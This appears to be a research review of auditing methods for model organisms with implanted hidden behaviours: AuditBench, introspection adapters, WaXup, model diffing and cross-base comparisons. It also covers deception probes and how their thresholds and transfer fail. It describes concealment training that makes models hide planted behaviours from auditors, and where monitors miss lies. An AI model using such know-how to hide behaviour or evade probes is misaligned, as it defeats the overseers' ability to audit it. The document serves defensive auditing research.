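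The information a tool draws out of a model organism could well depend on the base model. The researchers tuned their tools with a judge-based test that measures what a tool draws out without a full audit, but they published no scores for the Qwen copies.

Eight of the 13 configurations use only chat, text prompts or Petri, so part of the full comparison could be repeated without new interpretability tools. Running those eight on all 56 Qwen copies, with 16 audits per configuration on each copy, would take 7,168 audits.

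### What the researchers checked on Qwen

The researchers checked only how strongly the Qwen copies show their behaviours and how often they confess, and both were as intended. They released the copies hoping others would use them for auditing research. They note as a limitation that their main results come from a single base model and that tools may perform differently on others.

Their announcement almost certainly mentions Qwen3-32B by mistake. *Introspection Adapters* and *WaXup* both attached adapters trained on Qwen3-14B to the released copies, and those adapters would not fit Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers instead of 40.

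Although the Qwen copies passed the two checks, they may still be a weaker test than the Llama originals. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* applies a stricter test of behaviour, which only 7 of 13 Qwen organisms passed. If the whole set resembles those 13, nearly half of it shows the planted behaviour too weakly for us to learn much about an auditing tool from a failed audit. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the Llama organisms, so it is unclear whether Qwen learned the behaviours less well or whether the training recipe produces many weak organisms on any base model.

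### The correction to the KTO organisms

AuditBench's current Llama scores come from a second round of experiments. After the first round, the researchers had a language model search 11,060 investigator transcripts for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In 2,240 of them (20.3%), an organism finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. All but five of these transcripts came from organisms with KTO concealment training.

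The cause was an error in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs encouraged the model to write a user's message instead of an assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected organisms and reran every experiment in the paper. To check the fix, they sampled 200 responses from the worst-affected organism to each of 20 prompts. The share with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives.

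The error could have made audits easier or harder. An invented user message can reveal what kind of conversation the organism was trained on, which is the same leak that user sampling exploits. The investigator can also mistake the message for the hidden behaviour.

The March 2026 announcement still has the older figures, including a success rate of about 37% with chat alone, compared with 35.5% now. Some figures changed even for organisms the researchers had no reason to retrain. The organism that is sceptical of AI regulation had supervised concealment training, which the error did not affect. With chat alone, the investigator's success rate on it rose from 0% in the announcement to 1 in 16 in the current results.

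The Qwen copies were built from the same datasets, so their KTO versions presumably had the same fault. The researchers write that they retrained all affected organisms, which should include the Qwen copies, but their before-and-after test used only Llama. Anyone who audits the Qwen copies should first check that they have the corrected weights.

### Introspection adapters and the earlier scores

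The correction also affects the best-known AuditBench result from another team. *Introspection Adapters*, from April 2026, gave AuditBench's investigator an adapter that makes a Llama organism describe its own training. The investigator succeeded in 59% of audits with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best white-box tool. Based on these results, the researchers called their method state of the art.

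In AuditBench's current results, however, the best tool scores 58.0%. The next-best score of 53% fits the first round of experiments better, so the comparison probably used the organisms with the faulty training. If so, comparing the adapter's 59% with 58.0% would be no fairer, because the 59% would also come from the old organisms.

Only the KTO organisms, half of the 56, needed retraining. If the same tool was best in both rounds and its score on the other half stayed the same, its overall rise from 53% to 58% means it gained about 10 points on the retrained half. The adapter's score on that half might change just as much, in either direction. Until someone reruns the adapter on the corrected organisms, we don't know whether it beats the best scaffolded tool on Llama, let alone on another base model.

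### One method on both bases

*Introspection Adapters* also comes closest to comparing the two bases. Besides running full audits on Llama, the researchers measured the verbalization rate of AuditBench organisms on both Llama and Qwen3-14B. This rate is the share of an organism's answers that correctly describe its hidden behaviour when the adapter is attached. The adapters in this test had not had the final stage of preference training.

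On Qwen, the rate rose from 1.9% when the adapter was trained on one category of models to 10.0% with five categories. Adding two more made no further difference. On Llama, the researchers tried every combination of seven out of eight categories. The average rate was 25.6% when the combination included benign roleplay, a category of models trained to act as harmless experts, and the rate was 40.5% without it. The researchers suspect that training on so many harmless models teaches the adapter not to report harmful behaviour.

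The seven-category adapters on Qwen were trained with benign roleplay, so 25.6% is the fairer Llama figure to compare with Qwen's rate of about 10%. The adapter therefore elicited correct descriptions from the Llama organisms about two and a half times as often. The base model is only one possible reason. Llama is five times as large as this Qwen model, and the researchers found that the method works better on larger models. The two sets of organisms may also differ, since the Llama figures are for "misalignment-style" AuditBench organisms and at least one of the Qwen experiments used only those with supervised concealment training. Removing a single category from the adapter's training also changed the Llama rate by 15 points, about as much as the gap between the two base models.

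It is also hard to say what a lower verbalization rate would do to an actual audit. Suppose an organism describes its behaviour correctly in one answer out of ten, independently each time. An investigator that reads 50 answers would then see at least one correct description with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

Real organisms vary more than this. On Llama, the adapter never got a correct description from 6 of the 56 organisms. The investigator also has to pick out the correct descriptions from a larger number of false ones. An adapter with a rate of 10% might therefore help the investigator nearly as much as one with 26%, or much less. Running the investigator with the adapter on Qwen would show which, but no such result seems to exist.

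### WaXup's results on Qwen

*WaXup* is the largest published test on the Qwen copies and covers all 56. It addresses a weakness of introspection adapters: they memorise their training models. After 300 training steps, an ordinary adapter had trained on each of the 520 models about 18 times, and its AuditBench score had peaked. Further training lowered the score slightly.

Their remedy is to make extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones:

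θ̃ = ½θᵢ + ½θⱼ.

Here θᵢ and θⱼ are two fine-tuned models with different behaviours, and the merged model θ̃ shows a mixture of both. A language model writes one description covering both behaviours, and the adapter learns to produce it. The researchers obtained 16,778 such descriptions without fine-tuning more models. The adapter worked best when 75% of its training examples came from merged models.

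Averaged over six training runs, merging raised the verbalization rate by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. These two figures imply an increase from about 15% to about 20%. The same calculation gives approximate rates for each way of training the organisms:

| Behaviour learned from | Concealment training | Ordinary adapter | With merged models | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
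| Synthetic documents | Supervised | about 19% | about 23% | 3.7 |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | about 8% | about 8.5% | 0.36 |
| Transcripts | Supervised | about 18% | about 23% | 5.1 |
| Transcripts | KTO | about 17% | about 24% | 7.3 |

The order of difficulty on Qwen differs from that on Llama. AuditBench's investigator did worst on organisms trained on transcripts with KTO concealment training, while the adapters on Qwen did worst on those trained on synthetic documents with KTO. The WaXup researchers call this second group the most challenging setting in AuditBench, but AuditBench's own results don't support that. They suggest that these organisms are too unlike the 520 training models for the adapter to work well on them. Alternatively, the Qwen copies they used may still have had the KTO error, since the Llama organism it affected most was in this group.

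The different order may be unrelated to the change of base model. Investigator agents and introspection adapters are used to look for different things, and their success rates also measure different things. An adapter can fail on an organism whose behaviour an investigator would notice after a few questions. Telling whether the base model or the auditing method explains the difference would require verbalization rates for each of the four groups on Llama, from an adapter trained in the same way.

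WaXup's 20% also should not be compared with the 25.6% on Llama, because the two papers print different grading prompts, even though *WaXup* describes its prompt as the one from *Introspection Adapters*. Under the *Introspection Adapters* prompt, an answer passes if it identifies the same type of behaviour as the correct description. The *WaXup* prompt looks more lenient, because an answer passes if it would help an auditor who knows nothing about the behaviour, even if it only points to the right area.

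Such details matter even within the Qwen results. An ordinary adapter on Qwen scores about 10% in *Introspection Adapters* and about 15% in WaXup, although both papers use the same base and the same kind of training models. WaXup uses a different grading prompt and takes each adapter's highest score during training, which tends to raise the score. The difference between the two papers is as large as the improvement from merging.

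WaXup's comparison between its own adapters is more trustworthy, because both were graded the same way. A second, larger judge model agreed with the first on 95.7% of a sample of the answers and also scored the adapters trained on merged models higher. A person who graded 100 answers agreed with the first judge on 89. So there is decent evidence that merging helps on Qwen, but none yet for Llama.

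### Other methods

The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* has also had some success on Qwen. The auditor trains 3 to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in a model that already has it than in one that doesn't. Changing too many of the parameters makes this difference disappear. The method distinguished unmodified Qwen3-14B from all seven of the Qwen organisms that had passed the behaviour test.

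The seven-out-of-seven result isn't directly comparable with the 58%, because the task here is easier. AuditBench's investigator has to work out what the hidden behaviour is, whereas the auditor here already has the right candidate and only needs to confirm it. The count also excludes the six organisms that failed the behaviour test. A fair comparison with Llama would apply the same screening and fine-tuning to the Llama originals.

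Model diffing, which compares a fine-tuned model with its base, has produced mixed results on AuditBench. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues tested two versions. One, SVD rank truncation, works on the weights. The auditor subtracts each of the base model's matrices W from the organism's matrix W′ and splits the difference into a sum of simple parts, with the largest first:

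W′ − W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, u and v are vectors and σ gives the part's size. The auditor keeps only the first part, adds it back to W and questions the resulting model. The forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports that this can preserve the implanted behaviour while removing much of the effect of the concealment training.

The other version, adversarial decoding, compares the scores that the organism and a reference model give to each possible next word. It exaggerates the differences so that words connected with the hidden behaviour appear even if the organism would normally be very unlikely to choose them. The reference can be the base model or, if the auditor doesn't have that, a model given a safety prompt.

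Naphade and colleagues found that SVD rank truncation did much better than earlier methods on organisms trained on synthetic documents, but stayed close to the baseline on those trained on transcripts. Adversarial decoding performed about as well. They don't name the base model in their abstract, but they compare their results with the previous best methods, whose published audit scores are for Llama, so they probably used Llama. Their results therefore can't count as a repeat on a second base. SVD rank truncation would be one of the easier methods to try on Qwen, because it needs only the weights of the organism and its base, not a trained tool.

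*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses organisms that its researchers trained themselves on both base models, and it reports settings taken from the record of each training run. This avoids the uncertainty over which version of the released organisms a team has downloaded. Running AuditBench's investigator on both versions of each behaviour would give the direct comparison between base models that is still missing. But it would cover only four of the 14 behaviours, and only organisms trained on synthetic documents, which on Llama were easier to audit than the others.

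## What happens when the same behaviour is implanted in a different base model?

*The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on this question, though its models are about seventy times smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Szablewski and colleagues trained the same three behaviours into OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using the same set of recipes, and then tried to recover the behaviours from both models. They used Gemma mainly to check whether their results about recipes held in another model, so some detailed results exist only for OLMo.

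### Matching the two bases

The behaviours are harmless. One group of organisms gives false advice about baking cakes, such as adding a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Another recommends Italian dishes when a user asks an open question about food, and another mentions submarines whenever the topic is military.

The researchers trained each behaviour into each base model in seven ways. Six start from a finished chat model and use transcript distillation, synthetic documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), each with either the behaviour's data alone or that data plus an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh, integrated DPO, reruns one of the base model's own training stages with altered data. For OLMo, that stage has about 378,000 preference pairs, and the researchers changed or added fewer than 2.5% of them.

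Integrated DPO was done differently on Gemma. The researchers didn't have Gemma's original training data, so they gave the finished model an extra stage of training on OLMo's preference pairs and changed that stage instead. Their other Gemma organisms also start from a model with this extra stage. The experiment therefore compares OLMo with a Gemma that has had some of OLMo's training, and two models straight from their developers might differ more.

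This table shows how closely the researchers matched the expression rates:

| Behaviour | OLMo, unmodified | OLMo organisms | Gemma, unmodified | Gemma organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cake advice | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% | 2.8% | 28.7–31.7% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% | 2.8% | 9.2–14.7% |
| Submarines (without document-trained organisms) | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% | 15.2% | 72.2–78.2% |

Every organism in the main results came within 6 percentage points of the integrated one for the same behaviour and base, except the OLMo cake organisms trained on documents, which were slightly lower.

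The 61 organisms include 21 on each base. The other 19 are all OLMo models. Fourteen of them repeat the cake organisms with the training data in a different order, and five repeat the submarine organisms with newly generated data.

The study uses four white-box methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. In the main results, it applies all four to the difference in activations between an organism and an earlier version of the same model. The comparison between base models covers only activation oracles and steering.

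In the oracle test, the researchers ran each organism on 20 prompts unrelated to its behaviour, and the oracle described the activation differences. A language model that had not been told the behaviour read 250 of these descriptions at a time and guessed what the training had changed. The score is the share of correct guesses at the better of two layers. In the steering test, they added the average activation difference to the organism's activations while it answered another 20 unrelated prompts. A language model compared the steered and unsteered answers and proposed a behaviour, and a judge graded the proposal from 1 to 5.

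### The order of the recipes can change

For each auditing tool, Szablewski and colleagues ranked the seven training recipes by how easily the tool revealed a behaviour, then checked whether the ranking was the same on Gemma. They didn't rank the tools against each other, and their scores can't be used to tell whether the best tool changes with the base model, because an oracle's percentage and a steering grade out of 5 are on different scales.

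The effect of changing the base model varied by behaviour. For Italian food, the recipes ranked much the same on both bases, with both the oracles and steering, but for cake advice the rankings differed substantially. Results for the submarine organisms were mixed. The researchers conclude that a technique validated on one base needs testing on others before anyone assumes its results generalise.

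The effect of integrated DPO did carry over between the two base models. For all three behaviours, it gave essentially the lowest or second-lowest score with the oracles and with steering. This is encouraging for anyone building hard test cases, because the recipe seems to make a behaviour harder to read even on Gemma, where it only imitates a stage of the original training.

The cake result should be interpreted cautiously because that behaviour was generally hard to read whatever the recipe, and when most scores are low, small changes can reorder them. Luck in training is a less likely explanation, at least on OLMo, where scores hardly changed when the researchers retrained the cake organisms with the data in two other orders. They did not repeat this test on Gemma or for the other two behaviours. They also did not report an overall measure of the base model's effect, such as a correlation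 between the two rankings.

The researchers applied steering at layers 7, 14 and 15 of OLMo's 16 layers and at layers 12, 24 and 25 of Gemma's 26, then reported the best result. OLMo's logit-lens score, the share of probability that falls on words related to the behaviour, depended heavily on the layer. For the submarine organism trained only on transcripts, it rose from 0.3% at layer 14 to 69% at layer 15, the last layer. For the integrated Italian food organism, it fell from 2.4% at layer 7 to about 0.01% at layer 15.

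The base also seems to have mattered for one black-box test. As a control, the researchers had a language model guess each behaviour from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It did very poorly on most organisms on either base, but moderately well on the OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents. It did not do as well on the Gemma versions, although they mentioned submarines out of context about as often (1.6% and 1.8% of the time, compared with 1.0% and 2.0% on OLMo). The researchers left these organisms out of the main results on both bases, so the white-box comparison for submarines covers five recipes instead of seven.

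### Recipe and data matter at least as much

The effects of recipe and data are better documented than the effect of the base model. Oracle accuracy averaged 10.8% on integrated organisms, compared with 41.1% on trained organisms in general. When only the source of the submarine training data changed, from rewritten existing answers to data generated from scratch, the new organisms were consistently harder to read, although they had the same behaviour and similar expression rates. Adding unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight oracle comparisons on OLMo, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

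There is good reason to think the base model matters, but no evidence here that it matters more than the recipe. A benchmark that added a second base model but used only one recipe would still miss a large source of variation.

The two factors are also hard to pull apart, because the bases needed different amounts of training to reach the same expression rate. These are some of the organisms for which the researchers used the same learning rate on both:

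| Behaviour | Training data | Examples for OLMo | Examples for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake advice | Preference pairs only | 2,688 | 384 |
| Cake advice | Transcripts and unrelated text | 6,720 | 3,328 |
| Italian food | Documents and unrelated text | 1,152 | 112 |
| Italian food | Transcripts and unrelated text | 3,904 | 560 |
| Italian food | Preference pairs only | 2,560 | 2,816 |
| Submarines | Transcripts only | 1,040 | 240 |

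Leaving aside integrated DPO, 15 combinations of behaviour and recipe used the same learning rate on both bases. Gemma needed fewer examples in 14 of them, sometimes seven or ten times fewer. If a team trains both models on the same data, their expression rates will therefore probably differ. If it matches the expression rates, as Szablewski and colleagues did, one model gets much less training, which could itself make the behaviour harder to read. Matching expression rates is probably still the better choice for testing auditing tools, but any remaining difference between the bases may be partly due to the amount of training.

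The researchers acknowledge two larger limits. Models of about a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated behaviours, and the submarine and Italian food behaviours are only stand-ins for deception and sandbagging. A model organism that hides a goal from its auditor may depend on abilities that neither of these models has. The result is evidence that rankings can change with the base model, but it can't be used to estimate how much they would change between Llama 3.3 70B and another large model.

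### Organisms taught by a different base

Each of Szablewski and colleagues' distilled organisms was a "student" that learned from the answers of a "teacher" built on the other base. The students expressed the behaviours about as often as their teachers but were much harder to read. Oracle accuracy averaged 16.3% for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for directly trained organisms on the same base. The average was lower for every behaviour and on both bases.

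How far oracle accuracy fell depended on how the teacher had learned the behaviour. Accuracy was 28.9% for students whose teachers were trained on transcripts, 21.7% for those whose teachers were trained on documents, and 5.6% for those whose teachers were trained with DPO.

The researchers always chose a teacher with the other base to avoid subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data. The experiment therefore doesn't separate two possible causes of the drop. The researchers suggest that organisms are easy to read partly because their training data is stylistically odd, and that a student avoids this by learning from the teacher's everyday answers. Alternatively, the mismatch between the bases may weaken the trace. Training some students on teachers with the same base would help distinguish these causes, though subliminal learning could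 then affect the result.

Another group of students learned from unmodified models that showed the behaviour only when prompted to. These teachers also had the opposite base from their students, yet the oracles identified the students' behaviours unusually well. If that result is sound, learning from a different base doesn't by itself make a behaviour hard to identify. But these students may have been easier targets. Their teachers brought up the behaviour in up to 12.5% of unrelated answers, and some of the students were easy to identify from ordinary conversation.

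AuditBench's transcript organisms resemble this last group, because they too learned from a different model that was only acting out the behaviour.

### The same trace on seven models

A 2025 study took one auditing method to more bases. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues collected 33 organisms on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters:

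| Implanted behaviour | Base models | Organisms |
|---|---|---|
| False facts learned from documents | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | 20 |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 6 |
| Hiding a word in a guessing game | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 6 |
| Love of cats, learned from number sequences | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |

The method compares an organism with its base on text that has nothing to do with the implanted behaviour. The auditor runs both models on 10,000 web texts and records the activations of the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For the token at position j, the average difference is

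δⱼ = average of (hⱼ,organism − hⱼ,base),

where h is the activation. The auditor then turns δⱼ into words in two ways. One is to add it to the organism's activations as a steering vector. The other, called Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, so that the next word reveals what the vector represents. For an organism trained on cake recipes, words such as "Culinary" come out, even though the web texts weren't about food.

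An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could ask the models up to five questions. It identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat but had 50 questions. The trace was therefore readable in organisms from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which is good evidence that the method transfers between base models when the auditor recomputes the difference for each one.

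Minder and colleagues also tested whether the base affected the agents' grades, which run from 1 to 5. They fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

log [P(grade ≥ k) / P(grade < k)] = b_tool + b_questions + b_base + … − c_k.

Each b is one factor's effect on the odds of reaching a given grade, and c_k sets how hard it is to reach grade k. The effects varied across base models, but most of their uncertainty ranges included zero. Only Gemma 2 9B had a modest negative effect.

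This is weaker evidence that rates transfer than it sounds. An uncertainty range that includes zero may also include sizeable effects, particularly when some bases have only three organisms. Most bases also have only one type of organism. For example, Gemma 2 9B appears only in the word-guessing game, so its negative effect depends heavily on a comparison with Qwen3 1.7B, the only other model trained on that game. The statistical model has separate terms for the tool and the base but none for their combination, so it can't show whether the method's advantage over plain chat differed between bases.

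The bases differed more clearly when the researchers added increasing amounts of ordinary web text to a fixed set of 40,000 training documents about a false fact. On Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with one web text for every ten documents. On Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B it faded more gradually, and on Qwen some words related to the fact never went away. A team that worked only on Llama would have concluded that a little web text is enough to hide the trace.

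Adding the extra text also made Llama learn the false facts less well, an effect that was much smaller on the other two models. Part of the difference may therefore be because the behaviour was weaker in Llama, not better hidden. Szablewski and colleagues held expression rates constant and did not find that unrelated text reliably hides a behaviour.

Minder and colleagues also report that training on fewer documents leaves a fainter trace and a weaker belief in the false fact, which is why the unequal amounts of training in the OLMo and Gemma comparison are a concern. They found that fine-tuning seemed to change the internal representations of Gemma 3 1B, the model Szablewski and colleagues later used, more broadly than those of Qwen3 1.7B or Llama 3.2 1B. Swapping some of the Gemma organism's activations for those of the original model disrupted the organism whichever direction the researchers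 chose. Tools that assume a fine-tuned model still works much like its base might have more trouble with such a model.

### Did the best way to extract a secret change with the base?

The secret-keeping organisms from Cywiński and colleagues (2025) look well suited to this question because they use both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how well a small auditor model did when it asked for the secret directly and received extra information from one tool. The Gemma columns give the percentage of correct guesses. The Llama column gives the similarity, out of 100, between the true instruction and the best of five guesses.

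| Tool | Secret word (Gemma) | User's gender (Gemma) | Encoded instruction (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 50.5 | 13.4 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 66.2 | 21.4 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 1.4 | 87.0 | 26.3 |
| Prefilling | 4.3 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| User sampling | 7.2 | 97.7 | 96.8 |

User sampling came first in all three columns, narrowly ahead of prefilling. The best technique was the same on both bases, but this is a poor test because the two bases were given different secrets. The secret itself also matters a lot, since user sampling scored 97.7 in one Gemma column and 7.2 in the other. The low score arose because training had suppressed the English word so strongly that the organism would name a wrong word instead. Prefilling worked much better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

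The best white-box tool was different in every column. Because it differed even between two secrets on the same Gemma model, its change on Llama is weak evidence that the base model matters. Cywiński and colleagues also chose the layers differently for the two models. They picked the Gemma layers by testing, but had to use layer 50 of Llama because it was the only one with a published sparse autoencoder.

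The wording of a prefill mattered far more for the gender secret on Gemma than for the encoded instruction on Llama. On a separate validation set, ten prefills for the gender secret had success rates from 44.6% to 88.0%, while ten for the encoded instruction all scored between 98% and 100%. Llama's instruction may be easier to extract, because it appears in the prompt and the original model can already decode some Base64. A team that reused one prefill from Llama on Gemma without testing alternatives could have lost about half of its success rate and attributed the loss to the method.

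Training the gender secret into Llama would provide a real comparison and take fairly little compute. The dataset has only 500 examples that introduce the secret, plus a few hundred that teach the model to hide it and a larger amount of ordinary chat.

### Some behaviours don't appear on every base

All of these comparisons depend on the behaviour taking hold, and sometimes it doesn't. The clearest example is subliminal learning, in which researchers have trained models on number sequences written by a model with a preference for cats, to see whether the preference carries over. When Minder and colleagues looked for organisms of this kind in 2025, they found a reliable preference for the intended animal in only one open model, Qwen2.5 7B. Their single organism of this type therefore can't show anything about transfer between base models.

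Emergent misalignment also varies with the base model. Minder and colleagues took their six organisms from the collection that Turner, Soligo and colleagues published in 2025, and chose the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B versions because these showed the strongest misalignment. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on bad advice, and only one became noticeably misaligned. This could be because they used other base models or because they mixed the advice with ordinary chat.

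Choosing organisms that clearly misbehave makes sense for a study of auditing tools, but it introduces a selection effect. Researchers keep only the combinations of base model and behaviour that work best, so the published organisms probably make base models look more alike than they are. A tool's average score across base models then applies only to those that took up the behaviour well.

The results from 2026 suggest that many of these differences are a matter of degree. Szablewski and colleagues implanted all three of their behaviours in both OLMo and Gemma when they adjusted the training for each model, though the behaviours were simple. If one base model needed ten times as many examples as another, a team that used the same training recipe for both would mistake that difference for a failure.

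Even a written instruction doesn't produce the same behaviour on both models. The researchers needed one sentence about submarines to make the unmodified OLMo mention them about as often as its trained organisms did. For Gemma, they wrote several paragraphs of rules, most of them to keep submarines out of unrelated answers. Gemma still mentioned submarines in only 62.5% of its answers on military topics, 15 percentage points below the integrated organism it was meant to match.

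## Do deception probes work on model families other than the one they were developed on?

Training data for deception probes also usually comes from written instructions. Researchers tell a model to lie, record its activations, and fit a classifier that separates them from activations recorded when the model is told to be honest. Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built such a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Others have since rebuilt the probe on about thirty models, where it detects prompted lies much better than chance. There is far less evidence that a probe built on one family works on another without being rebuilt, or that probes detect lies in trained model organisms from more than one family.

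### How a probe gets its score and its threshold

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe's training method. The researchers enter a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, as the model's answer to two different system prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be honest, and the other tells it to pretend to be deceptive. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe reads the activations before the statement has become true or false. The statement's words are the same in both cases, so the probe can only learn how the system prompt changed the activations.

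The probe itself is a logistic regression. For an activation h at one layer, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the model had the deceptive prompt. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the deceptive copies and low for the honest ones. To score a new answer of T tokens, the auditor averages over the tokens:

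s = (1/T) · Σ (w·hₜ + b).

The auditor then needs a threshold above which an answer counts as a lie. A common choice is the score that only 1% of honest answers exceed, which depends on the model. Suppose, for example, that the scores of honest answers from model X follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of lies follow the same curve with a mean of 3. The 1% threshold is then 2.33. Every score is one point higher on model Y and one point lower on model Z, but the auditor keeps the threshold from X.

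| Model | AUROC | Honest answers flagged | Lies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Y | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| Z | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it only compares lies with honest answers from the same model. But in 10,000 honest answers, the auditor would get about 100 false alarms on X and more than 900 on Y. On Z, the probe would miss most of the lies. The auditor can fix this by resetting the threshold, which takes only a sample of honest answers from the new model.

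Thresholds can also be set incorrectly on a single model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores an answer by averaging its token scores. With a threshold set from those averages, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test instead of 96%.

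### Why a probe can't simply be moved

A probe's weights work only on the model it was trained on, even if another model's activations are the same size. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B activations both have 8,192 numbers per token, so a Llama probe would run on the Qwen model without an error, but the scores would probably be meaningless.

A probe's score depends on how a model arranges information in its activations, as a toy example with two numbers per activation shows. Suppose an activation is h = (3, 1) and the probe's weights are w = (1, 0), which gives a score of 3. A second model could hold the same information with its activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that h becomes (−1, 3). The same weights would then give a score of −1.

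Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). The researcher runs the same set of anchor texts through both models and describes every other activation by how similar it is to the anchors' activations. With k anchors a₁ to aₖ, the new description of h is

r(h) = [cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, aₖ)], where cos(h, a) = h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖).

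In the toy model, take the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation (3, 1) has the description (0.95, 0.32). In the second model, the anchors are also rotated, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the activation (−1, 3) has the same description. As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains, cosine similarity measures only the angle between two activations, whatever coordinates a model uses. The description also has k numbers in every model, so the same probe can be used on models of different sizes.

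This cancels a rotation or a change of overall scale. Model families differ in other ways because they have different architectures and training data, so only an experiment can show whether a probe will transfer. Moschella and colleagues left open how the choice of anchors affects what the descriptions can express, and a poor set of anchors could lose the information a deception probe needs.

### Moving one probe between three small models

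In *Rift*, a single-author preprint, Nyoma (2026) used relative representations to move a deception probe between models from three families (Qwen2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Phi-3-mini 3.8B). Nyoma collected honest answers and lies about 24 facts from geography, science and history, and represented each response by how similar its activations were to those of 48 neutral anchor prompts, measured 65% of the way through each model. Nyoma then applied a probe trained on one model's similarities to another model's, without retraining.

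Across the six possible transfers from one model family to another, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. All the lies in this test came from one role-playing prompt, so the probe might have learned to recognise the prompt. Nyoma therefore added a bluffing game in which the model has to invent a lie and make the user believe it. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other did worse but stayed well above chance.

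| What changes between training and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model family | 0.933 on average |
| Kind of lie | 0.873 on average |
| Family and kind of lie | 0.821 on average |
| Family, with prompt lengths matched: Qwen and SmolLM2 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Family, with prompt lengths matched: Qwen to Phi-3 | Near 0 |

The last two rows control for prompt length. The prompts that asked for a lie were longer than the plain questions, so Nyoma padded the plain questions with filler. The probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, but transfers involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. When the probe trained on Qwen was tested on Phi-3, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning it scored almost every honest answer as more deceptive than almost every lie.

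Length may not be the whole explanation, because the filler itself raised the distance between the honest and lying descriptions in Phi-3's activations to 0.35, compared with about 0.10 in the other two models. Nyoma calls the Phi-3 result unresolved, but the abstract gives the 0.933 without mentioning it.

Nyoma concludes that deception has a partly universal linear geometry, meaning that the direction separating lies from honest answers is similar across model families. After the length control, the evidence for this comes from a single pair of families, with models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. The largest model in the transfer tests is about 18 times smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. (A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model appears elsewhere in the preprint but not in these tests.)

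A probe may also work across models by detecting a request to say something false rather than the lie itself. Both the role-playing prompt and the bluffing game include such a request. A better test would include the same request in every prompt and compare the responses where the model complied with those where it didn't.

The experiment also leaves open whether a threshold set on one model would work on another. Nyoma standardised each of the 48 similarities separately for each model, which requires a batch of answers from the new model. The batches were balanced between lies and honest answers. An auditor's batch would probably contain far fewer lies, which would shift the standardised values.

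*Rift* also includes a score that needs no trained weights and no anchors. It splits a matrix of hidden states into simple parts and measures how much of the total lies outside the eight largest:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

where each σ is the size of one part. In all three models tested without fine-tuning, the lie scored higher than the honest answer to the same question every time (18, 40 and 34 pairs). But honest answers averaged 0.117 on Phi-3 and 0.198 on Qwen2.5 7B. A cutoff of 0.15 would therefore pass the average honest answer on Phi-3 and flag it on Qwen, just as in the invented example.

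Probes can also avoid the problem of coordinates by using output probabilities, which mean the same thing in every model. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trained probes on these probabilities and applied them without retraining to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 109 billion parameters. Many of the probes kept much of their accuracy across families. However, they detect attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, so the result doesn't establish that deception probes would transfer too.

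### Rebuilding the probe on each model

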